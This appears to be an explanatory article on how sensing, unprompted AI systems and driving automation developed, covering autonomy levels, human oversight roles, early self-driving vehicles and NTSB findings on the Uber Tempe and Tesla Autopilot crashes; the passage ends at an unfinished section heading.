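# AI systems with sensors and live data: how they came to act without being prompted, and who oversees them

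## What it means for an AI system to sense and to act without a prompt

Many AI systems take in information directly from their surroundings, through sensors or live feeds from other computers. Sensors are devices that turn things like light, sound, motion or distance into data. Many systems also start work without a person asking. For example, a driverless taxi brakes for a cyclist nobody pointed out to it, and an assistant program sorts its owner's email overnight. Sensing and unprompted action often go together, but a system can do either without the other.

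Researchers have long used the word "agent" for systems that both sense and act. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors (the parts that carry out actions), which is broad enough to include a thermostat. A 1997 definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser adds that the system acts over time and that its actions affect what it senses later. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition, and the wordings it quotes from OpenAI and Anthropic mention neither sensors nor what causes an agent to act. In current use, the word usually means an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as sending messages, running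 code or moving a machine.

### The control loop

Franklin and Graesser's addition describes what engineers call a control loop, in which a system repeatedly senses, estimates its situation, decides, acts, and senses the result. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a set distance behind the one in front, is a small example. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and should stay two seconds behind, the gap should be 60 metres.

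The radar measures a gap of 62 metres to the car in front, and half a second later a gap of 60 metres. By comparing the two readings, the software estimates that the gap is closing at 4 metres per second, so the car in front must be travelling at about 26 metres per second. The gap is exactly right now but will soon be too short, so the software slows the car. It then uses the next readings to check whether that was enough. If the gap is still closing too fast, the software brakes harder, and if the gap opens up, it lets the speed rise again.

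Because the result of each action comes back as new data, the software corrects its errors on the next pass and does not need to predict exactly how the brakes will grip on a wet road. The same cycle can also go wrong quickly when the readings are bad. If the radar stops detecting the car in front, the software treats the road as empty and speeds up.

A basic chatbot has no such cycle. It takes one typed message, produces a reply and stops. If its advice on fixing a boiler fails, the program receives no information about the failure unless the person comes back and types it in. Any loop here depends on the person, who does all the sensing and acting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this a "mediated" environment, one that a system can affect only through human intermediaries.

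### Three questions inside one word

SAE International, an engineering body, rejects the word "autonomous," which people tend to apply to the car but not to the chatbot. Its standard *J3016* (2021), which sets out the driving levels described below, objects that some people use the word only for full automation and others for any automation at all, and that in law it means self-government, which no car has.

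Three questions help describe how an AI system senses and acts. The first is where its information comes from: a person types it, software fetches it, or a sensor measures it. The second is what starts the system. This trigger may be a user's prompt, a timer, an outside event such as an arriving message, or a loop that never stops. The third is what the system may do without asking: only make suggestions, take actions that someone can undo, or take actions that nobody can undo.

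| System | Where the information comes from | What starts it | What it may do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Sensed: room temperature | A continuous loop | Act reversibly: switch the heating on or off |
| Chatbot | Typed by the user | A prompt | Suggest: its only output is text |
| Assistant that reads email overnight | Fetched from the mailbox | A timer, or a new message | Depends on its permissions: draft a reply (suggest), file a message (reversible), send a reply (irreversible) |
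| Driverless taxi | Sensed by cameras and other sensors, with maps and bookings fetched | A booking starts the trip; a continuous loop drives it | Act irreversibly: steer and brake among people |

The thermostat and the taxi are similar in the first two columns but differ widely in the last. A thermostat runs for years with nobody watching, and hardly anyone worries, because the worst it can usually do is leave a room too hot or too cold.

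Sensors alone do not make a system autonomous. A security camera that only records does not act on what it sees. A car that monitors the driver's blind spot and flashes a warning has sensors and software, but under J3016 it has no driving automation because the person still does all the driving. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly give a system that can only observe a 0 in every environment. Their grid scores a system's power over the world from 0 to 5, according to how much it can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on physical things. They acknowledge that the grid is rough. Read literally, it would give a thermostat a 3, because even a weak system scores 3 if it acts directly on the physical world.

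The email assistant is the reverse case, since it has no camera or microphone but acts while its owner sleeps. Michael Wooldridge's 1999 definition of an agent already allowed for programs whose environment consists of files and messages. Such a program has "software sensors", which report changes in that environment as a thermometer reports changes in a room. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives an even simpler example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator. This agent can do almost nothing, but it is highly autonomous if it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums unsupervised.

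The last of the three questions has the most to do with harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Both could read the same market data and reach the same bad conclusion, but a person has to accept the first program's recommendation before it leads to a trade.

### Who watches the road

The best-known scale for dividing work between a person and a machine is J3016, a standard for driving. It sorts driving features into six levels according to who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to what is there, and who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits.

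| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Shared: the system does one of the two | Person | Person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person, when alerted |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
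| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System, wherever a human driver could cope |

The duty to watch the road passes from person to system between Level 2 and Level 3 of driving automation. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the levels, gives this rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." A Level 2 car may steer, accelerate and brake for an hour, but the person behind the wheel is still driving. According to a summary chart from SAE International (2021), this is true even when the driver's feet are off the pedals.

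At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must remain ready to take over when the system calls for it, and the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after the call. SAE International uses a fire alarm to explain the difference between monitoring and being ready to respond. People can notice an alarm without having monitored it, but they have to be able to hear it. For the same reason, a Level 3 user may not fall asleep. At Level 4, anyone in the car is a passenger and does not have to be ready to take over. If something breaks and nobody responds, the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

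The scale covers only sustained driving, so automatic emergency braking counts as Level 0, although in a crisis it acts faster than any driver and without anyone's approval. The scale also leaves out the choice of where and when to travel, so even at Level 5 someone other than the driving system picks the destination.

Levels 1 to 4 also have an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the feature can use a digital map or follow the car ahead. If they stay hidden for longer, it signals the person to take over driving.

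A level therefore means little without its domain, and SAE International says that a higher level is not a better one. Driverless airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks behind barriers. A Level 3 system for open roads, with mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to engineer.

A level also does not describe how well a feature works in practice. The manufacturer assigns it to state what the feature is for and what the person is supposed to do, and no test can confirm it. A Level 3 user who falls asleep is still formally the backup. The scale therefore helps settle whose job it was to watch, but it is little help in finding out whether anyone did. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale, and found a gap between the clarity it is meant to provide and what those groups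 understand. They also concluded that a clearly better scale would be hard to devise.

### Five roles for the person using an agent

Software agents have no road to monitor, so Feng and colleagues based their scale on what the user still has to do. Its five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels by imagining five ways the same agent could handle a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

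When the user is an operator, they plan the work and do the searching. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked, and acts only when the user requests or approves it. When the user is a collaborator, they share the work with the agent. The agent might read the literature while the user analyses the data, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. When the user is a consultant, they no longer work on the task directly. The agent plans and carries out most of it, checks with the user on direction, and takes comments and requests for changes.

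The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. In the example, it asks for a login and later for a yes or no on the format of the final report. The agent delivers the finished report to an observer without consulting them. The observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

All five versions use the same model, tools, computer and request. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a very able agent to check with its user before every step, or let a mediocre one run alone on a narrow job. If they are right, companies cannot justifiably present greater autonomy as an automatic result of better models.

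The argument is persuasive, though the five versions are sketches, not experiments. The separation is less clear in the test that the same essay proposes for measuring autonomy. An evaluator would first run the agent without help, then add human involvement step by step until the agent reaches a set success rate. The less help it needs, the higher its level, and an agent that succeeds alone gets the top level. The score therefore depends heavily on the agent's capability, which the framework set out to keep separate from autonomy. Feng and colleagues also concede that neighbouring levels may differ little in danger, since an agent that needs only one click of approval to carry out a harmful act is about as risky as one that needs none.

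Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, so every level of their scale, even the observer's, begins with a request. J3016 likewise leaves out the decision to start a trip. Both scales describe who does the work once it is under way, and neither covers an assistant that starts on a timer, so the trigger needs a separate question.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

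People can oversee a system before it acts, while it acts or afterwards. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action first. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead while a person watches and can step in. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, uses the term "after-the-loop" for review after the event, in which someone examines what the system did and feeds the findings back.

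The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI use "in the loop" and "on the loop" a little differently. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the guidelines describe as often neither possible nor desirable. Being on the loop includes helping to design the system as well as monitoring it.

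A driver using a Level 2 feature is on the loop. A Level 3 user fits neither term well, because they have no duty to watch but must still step in. In a driverless taxi, the passenger approves the trip, but no one can approve each movement of the wheel because the steering loop runs too fast for a person to keep up. *Principles into Practice* warns that "in the loop" is ambiguous until someone specifies which loop.

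The same ambiguity appears in software. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. One AutoGen setting controls whether an agent consults a person at every step, only about when to stop, or never. Three researchers read the code of ten applications built on AutoGen and put seven in the "never" group. Their agreement was fairly good, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though ten applications is a small sample. One of the seven, Dream Team, had a component that consulted a person, but the components that carried out the work ran without human involvement.

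## The first self-driving vehicles and the first rules for acting unasked, 1983 to 2007

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that watching a machine and stepping in when it fails can be harder than doing the job by hand. She was writing about the people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft, at a time when no car could drive itself through traffic.

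Designers often regard the operator as unreliable, she wrote, and automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't automate, which in practice are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings above and below the target. After a long time only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator also lacks a sense of what the plant has been doing recently. At manually run plants, operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense. An operator who has to act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this, and the plant is probably already behaving unusually.

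Monitoring is also difficult. Studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers can add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if a computer is used because it makes decisions faster and better than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

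She ran no experiment of her own, and some of the research she reviewed favours automation. In one study, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Her argument is therefore strongest where automation leaves a person with little to do, as it does for a driver whose car steers itself well nearly all the time. Crashes from 2016 onwards supported her argument.

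She suggested that operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where a failure develops within seconds, she argued, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might need the most spending on training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) repeats her argument against using unskilled supervisors, who would not know what to look for.

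### The first vehicles that steered by camera

Many early automated cars followed cables buried in the road. In 1977 engineers at Japan's Tsukuba Mechanical Engineering Laboratory built one that detected street markings with two cameras and reached 30 kilometres per hour. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh began research on computer-controlled vehicles in 1984, with military funding, and later built a series of them called Navlab, starting with a Chevrolet van full of computers.

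In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a neural network that could steer this van. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. ALVINN took in a coarse camera image of 30 by 32 points and an 8-by-32 grid of distances from a laser range finder. It used only the blue part of the colour image, where the road stood out best. One more input recorded whether the road in the previous image had been lighter or darker than its surroundings. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 steering outputs ranging from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction of the strongest output.

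Collecting enough pictures of real roads would have been slow, so Pomerleau wrote a program that generated 1,200 artificial ones. For each picture, the correct answer was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. Pomerleau trained the network by running through the set 40 times, adjusting the connections to reduce the difference between its outputs and the correct answers. On new artificial pictures, the trained network chose a direction within two steps of the correct one about 90 per cent of the time.

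On a real 400-metre path through woods on the campus, in sunny autumn weather, the van drove itself at half a metre per second, well below walking pace. A conventional image-processing program had reached twice that speed on a faster computer, but that approach had taken many months to develop, while the network trained in half an hour once the road generator existed.

The van drove just as well when Pomerleau replaced the distance grid with a constant one that showed no obstacles. The trial therefore showed that the network could follow a road, but gave no evidence that it could avoid obstacles. Forks were a known weakness because the network could produce a strong output for each branch, making the steering swing between them.

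Recordings of human driving later replaced the artificial roads as training data. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that the network could learn to drive in a new setting from less than five minutes of a person's driving. Because a good driver stays near the middle of the road, the recordings contained no examples of recovering from a mistake. The team created some by shifting the images sideways and correcting the steering angle to match.

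In July 1995 Pomerleau and a doctoral student, Todd Jochem, set out from Pittsburgh for San Diego in a minivan called Navlab 5. *Back to the Future* (Crowe and Jochem, 2015), a memoir of the trip, recounts that Pomerleau had pushed the ALVINN network about as far as it would go and had replaced it with RALPH, a program he wrote in a few months. RALPH located the lane from markings, road edges, ruts and even oil spots. The vehicle and its software cost less than $20,000. The minivan steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 per cent.

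That figure covers steering only. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*, so the minivan would be at Level 1 on SAE's scale. They also took the wheel at times because of newly paved roads without lane markings, low sun and shadows, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). The two people supervising the system had designed it and were looking for its weak points, so the trip is little guide to how well an ordinary driver would have supervised it.

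In Europe, Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich automated speed as well as steering. In 1994 their car VaMP and a twin vehicle drove more than 1,000 kilometres on a motorway in Paris, in heavy traffic and at up to 130 kilometres per hour. The cars changed lanes and overtook, though people sometimes intervened. The following year the team's re-engineered Mercedes travelled from Munich to Copenhagen and back. It exceeded 175 kilometres per hour on the autobahn and once went 158 kilometres without help, but on average a person had to step in every 9 kilometres. It drove itself about 95 per cent of the way, a lower share than Navlab 5's, but it handled much more of the work of driving.

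Pomerleau and Jochem then founded a company to sell a version of RALPH to operators of commercial vehicles. The product warned drivers when they were leaving their lane but did not steer.

### When should software act unasked?

Other researchers were asking what computers in offices and homes should do unprompted. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Mark Weiser of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, described what he called ubiquitous computing. He imagined hundreds of small networked computers in every room, so ordinary that people would stop noticing them.

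Weiser's laboratory was already trying out active badges, clip-on devices that broadcast the wearer's identity to receivers around the building. Doors opened only for the right badge, and the system forwarded telephone calls to whichever room the person was in. It also filled in people's diaries by combining a record of who had been in a room with the files open on the screen there. He stressed that none of this needed artificial intelligence, because a computer can adapt its behaviour a good deal using only data on which room it is in.

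Weiser's article includes a story about a woman called Sal, whose alarm clock detects that she is stirring and asks, "Coffee?" The clock can recognise only "yes" and "no". A sensor starts the exchange, but the system makes no coffee until Sal answers. Weiser also warned that a single rogue device in a room full of sensors could record everything that happened there, and that employers, officials or marketing firms could misuse records of people's movements. He expected encryption to protect private data if designers built it in from the start. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data, but it does little to stop misuse by an employer who runs the system.

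The story doesn't explain why the clock should ask about coffee rather than start the machine or stay silent. In 1999 Eric Horvitz treated that kind of choice as a calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, an add-on to the company's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save.

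There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or does not, and the program either acts or does not. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, compared with doing nothing. Let *C* be the cost of acting when the user does not want it, again compared with doing nothing. On average, acting then gains

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

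while doing nothing gains zero. Acting is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Horvitz shows the same threshold on a graph, as the point where the line for acting crosses the line for not acting.

If a useful meeting reminder does 4 units of good and a needless one does 1 unit of harm, the program should show the reminder whenever the probability that the user wants it is above 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. It should show some reminders that are probably unwanted, since four needless interruptions do no more harm than one missed meeting. If automatically making a wanted payment does 1 unit of good by saving the user a little trouble, and sending money by mistake does 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 0.95. Acting at a probability of 0.9 would then lose 1.1 units on average.

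The program can also ask the user before acting. Suppose that being asked about the payment is worth −0.1 to the user, whatever the answer. The program should then ask when the probability is between 0.1 and 0.995, which covers most cases. Below that range it should do nothing, and above it, it should pay without asking. Asking before giving the reminder would be pointless, because the question would interrupt the user about as much as the reminder itself.

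These values change with the situation. An interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and help is more valuable to a user in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut also waited longer to offer scheduling help when a message was long, because measurements from several users showed that people spent more time on long messages before they were ready for help. Horvitz also recommended reducing the trouble caused by wrong guesses. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose.

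The rule depends on numbers that are hard to get right. A program that estimates the probability at 0.97 when the true figure is 0.9 will send payments it should not. Someone also has to express the benefit and the harm on the same scale. LookOut came with default values, and users could change them or set the thresholds directly. Horvitz described how the program worked but reported no trial of whether it helped users.

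### Two races across the desert

In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched a race for vehicles that had to drive without human intervention. The first race, in March 2004, followed a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, with a time limit of ten hours and a prize of $1 million. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best covered 7.32 miles, about 5 per cent of the course. DARPA repeated the race on a new course in October 2005 and doubled the prize. Five of the 23 starters finished. Stanford University's entry, a modified Volkswagen called Stanley, won in just under 6 hours and 54 minutes.

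Tougher vehicles did not make the difference, since DARPA told competitors before both races that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup truck could physically complete the course. The winning team therefore treated driving as a software problem, according to its own account in *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006). The hard part was detecting obstacles in time and staying on the road, not finding the way. Two hours before the start in 2005, each team received a list of 2,935 points that marked the route, with its width and speed limits.

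Five lidars on Stanley's roof measured distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Each scanned a line across the ground ahead, and the software combined these lines into a map as the car moved. It marked a spot as an obstacle if two nearby readings differed too much in height. But the car pitched and rolled, and an error of less than half a degree in its estimated tilt could make flat road look like a barrier. In a test with the limit for height differences set at 15 centimetres, the software wrongly marked 12.6 per cent of the drivable ground as obstacles.

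The team found that false heights appeared mostly when some time had passed between the two readings, because the error in the estimated tilt drifted. So they made the software allow for more error as that time grew. They also tuned the software's settings on ground that a person had just driven over, and which was therefore known to be drivable. The error rate fell to 0.002 per cent.

Stanley's lidar map was reliable to about 22 metres, which was enough for driving at 25 miles per hour, but the team expected to need 35. At that speed, a car covers 22 metres in 1.4 seconds. The camera often showed the road 70 metres ahead, but drivable ground looks different depending on the light, the surface and the dust on the lens, so the software could not rely on a fixed description of it.

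The solution was to use lidar data to learn what drivable ground looked like in the camera image. The software chose a patch 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lidars had found to be clear, and calculated where that patch appeared in the image. It used the pixels inside the patch as examples of drivable ground at that moment, and built a short list of their typical colours, with the amount of variation around each. It then marked a pixel in the rest of the image as drivable if its colour was close to one on the list and it belonged to a region connected to the patch.

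The software updated the list with every image. If the light shifted slightly, it adjusted a colour already on the list. If the surface changed, it added a new colour, and when the list was full it dropped the colour with the fewest examples. Nobody had to label pictures by hand. When Stanley drove from pavement on to grass at the qualifying event, the camera software adapted in less than a second.

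Until then, however, it had classed the grass as undrivable. The team therefore used the camera only to control speed, not steering. If it showed no clear path within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 miles per hour, which gave the lidars time to detect obstacles. This follows the same logic as Horvitz's thresholds. Weak evidence is enough to justify slowing down because a needless slowdown loses a few seconds, while a needless swerve on a mountain pass could end the race.

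Thrun and colleagues estimated that without the camera Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes, possibly finishing behind Sandstorm, one of Carnegie Mellon's two robots. The camera may have decided who won, but Stanley would probably have finished without it. The improvement in Stanley's reliability looks more important. In December 2004 a person had to take over about once a mile during testing. By July 2005 this had fallen to once every 20 miles, and nobody had to take over in the last 418 miles before the qualifying event.

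Stanley's lidar data stalled 17 times during the race, for up to 1.1 seconds, and the mistimed readings put phantom obstacles on the map. The car swerved sharply four times to avoid them, and once it drove briefly onto the bank beside the road, but the bank was drivable and there was nobody in the next lane.

### What machines could handle alone by 2007

The desert races had no moving traffic. When one robot caught up with another, officials paused the slower one so the faster one could pass. A chase vehicle with a wireless emergency stop followed each robot. Thrun and colleagues wrote that Stanley could not drive in traffic and that its software could not distinguish tall grass from rocks.

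DARPA's Urban Challenge of 2007 added other traffic and made the robots choose their own routes through the course. Carnegie Mellon's Boss came first and Stanford's Junior second. The event showed that a machine could deal with other vehicles, at least on a course the organisers controlled, though the task was still far simpler than everyday driving.

In 1995 the Navlab team thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away, and a year before the Urban Challenge Thrun and colleagues still saw a need for more research before robots would be reliable enough for traffic on public roads. Bainbridge had expected people to keep a substantial role in automated systems in any case, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without human involvement. After the DARPA races, according to Carnegie Mellon University, car companies embraced the approach its researchers had argued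 for in the 1990s, adding automation to ordinary cars gradually. Under that plan a person would stay in the driver's seat with less and less to do, but would still have to take over when the system failed.

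## Human drivers as the backup, from 2016

By 2016 drivers were using Level 2 systems on ordinary journeys. The car steered and braked while the driver watched the road and took over when the car got something wrong. Companies developing driverless cars used the same arrangement to test prototypes on public roads, with a paid operator in the driver's seat.

People had good reasons to think this was a safe first step. Crashes killed 36,560 people on US roads in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, told the Senate that human error played a part in most of these deaths and that automation could prevent many crashes. A computer does not get drunk or tired, and an attentive person could deal with whatever it could not handle. Tesla told the NTSB that drivers could use its Autopilot system safely on both divided and undivided roads if they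 paid attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, set no standard for how a Level 2 system should keep its driver attentive. Safety therefore depended on drivers monitoring the system, a task that Bainbridge had argued people do badly.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and reported no sensor failures on the trip. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data and video.

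| Seconds before impact | Speed (miles per hour) | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead; software labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar detects her; new label: unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, moving along the lane to the left | Looking down |
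| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Label switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, moving along the lane to the left | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; too late to steer round it; a one-second hold on braking begins | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
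| 0.2 | 41 | Hold ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | 39 | Driving system switches off | Turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and an assumed goal, which for a vehicle was usually to continue along its lane. Each time it relabelled an object, it discarded the past positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software therefore alternated between predicting that she would stay still and that she would travel along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to look out for them.

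The software did not brake hard even after it predicted a collision. Uber had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. The braking could also strengthen by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the limit would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. When avoiding a collision required more braking than these limits allowed, the software held off braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second the software could check the hazard, or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator. If a collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, but it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

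The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

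That left the operator as the only backup. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

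It also found that Uber had contributed. About five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors rarely checked the video from the cameras facing the operators, yet in under a year the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when the label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the one-second hold. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. The company also put a second operator back in each car.

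### Four crashes on Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic lane steering. In May 2016 a Model S using it drove under a lorry's trailer crossing the road near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The driver had touched the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes on Autopilot, according to EHS Today (2017), and the car had warned him seven times to put his hands back on the wheel, according to Automotive Fleet's *Driver in Tesla Autopilot Crash Ignored Vehicle Warnings* (2017). NHTSA opened an investigation and closed it at the preliminary stage.

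The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) considers that crash alongside three later ones. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in almost the same way in Delray Beach, Florida, under a trailer crossing the road. Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads without cross-traffic, but drivers could switch it on almost anywhere it could detect lane markings. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five replied describing the steps they were taking. Tesla told investigators that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it.

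In the other two crashes, the cruise control sped up when it no longer had a car to follow. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, the car ahead of a Tesla changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 miles per hour. The Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

Two months later, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla was following another car on a motorway with worn lane markings. Autopilot steered left, into the triangle of pavement between the main road and an exit. About 3.9 seconds before impact, it no longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate from 62 miles per hour towards the 75 the driver had set. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 miles per hour. The driver, who died, had a game open on his phone and neither braked nor steered. He would probably have survived if the state had repaired the crash cushion in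 front of the barrier, which another car had flattened 11 days earlier.

In all four cases the NTSB blamed both the driver's inattention and a design that permitted it. But investigators study crashes, so their reports leave out the times when a driver noticed a problem and corrected it.

### How quickly people take over

Researchers have often measured how quickly drivers take over, mostly in driving simulators. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) found that average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour travels 85 metres in 2.72 seconds. Drivers tend to respond faster in an emergency and more slowly when they are busy with something else, especially something mentally demanding.

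Most of these experiments give drivers a clear signal to take over. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), for example, 37 people in a simulator worked on a side task until a countdown gave them 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice to take control, which they did by pressing a red button. This resembles Level 3, where the car must alert the driver to take over. A Level 2 driver often has to notice the problem unaided, as in the Mountain View crash, when Autopilot gave no warning. Times measured from a signal leave out the time a driver takes to notice the problem, which may be the longest part.

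People also get worse at detecting a system's failures as those failures become rarer, according to laboratory research cited in the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash.

Evidence from real driving is more encouraging, though it has some gaps. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from driver assistance. They analysed the 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car, leaving out takeovers for planned manoeuvres such as turns. In 65.6 per cent of cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system switched off. Drivers were also more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted, which suggests that many were watching and disliked what the system was doing.

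The danger often grew briefly after drivers took over. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. A 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives 4 seconds. In 2,031 takeovers the gap was still closing when the system switched off, and in 78.5 per cent of these the shortest time to collision came in the five seconds after the switch rather than the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Some of this added danger is unavoidable because the gap keeps shrinking until the brakes have slowed the car enough, so a takeover needs a safety margin.

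The 364 drivers may not be typical. All the recordings came from cars running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that can also record while the factory system drives. People who install it are probably unusually interested in the technology. The data also include only takeovers, so they cannot show how often drivers failed to take over when they needed to.

### Checking that the driver is watching

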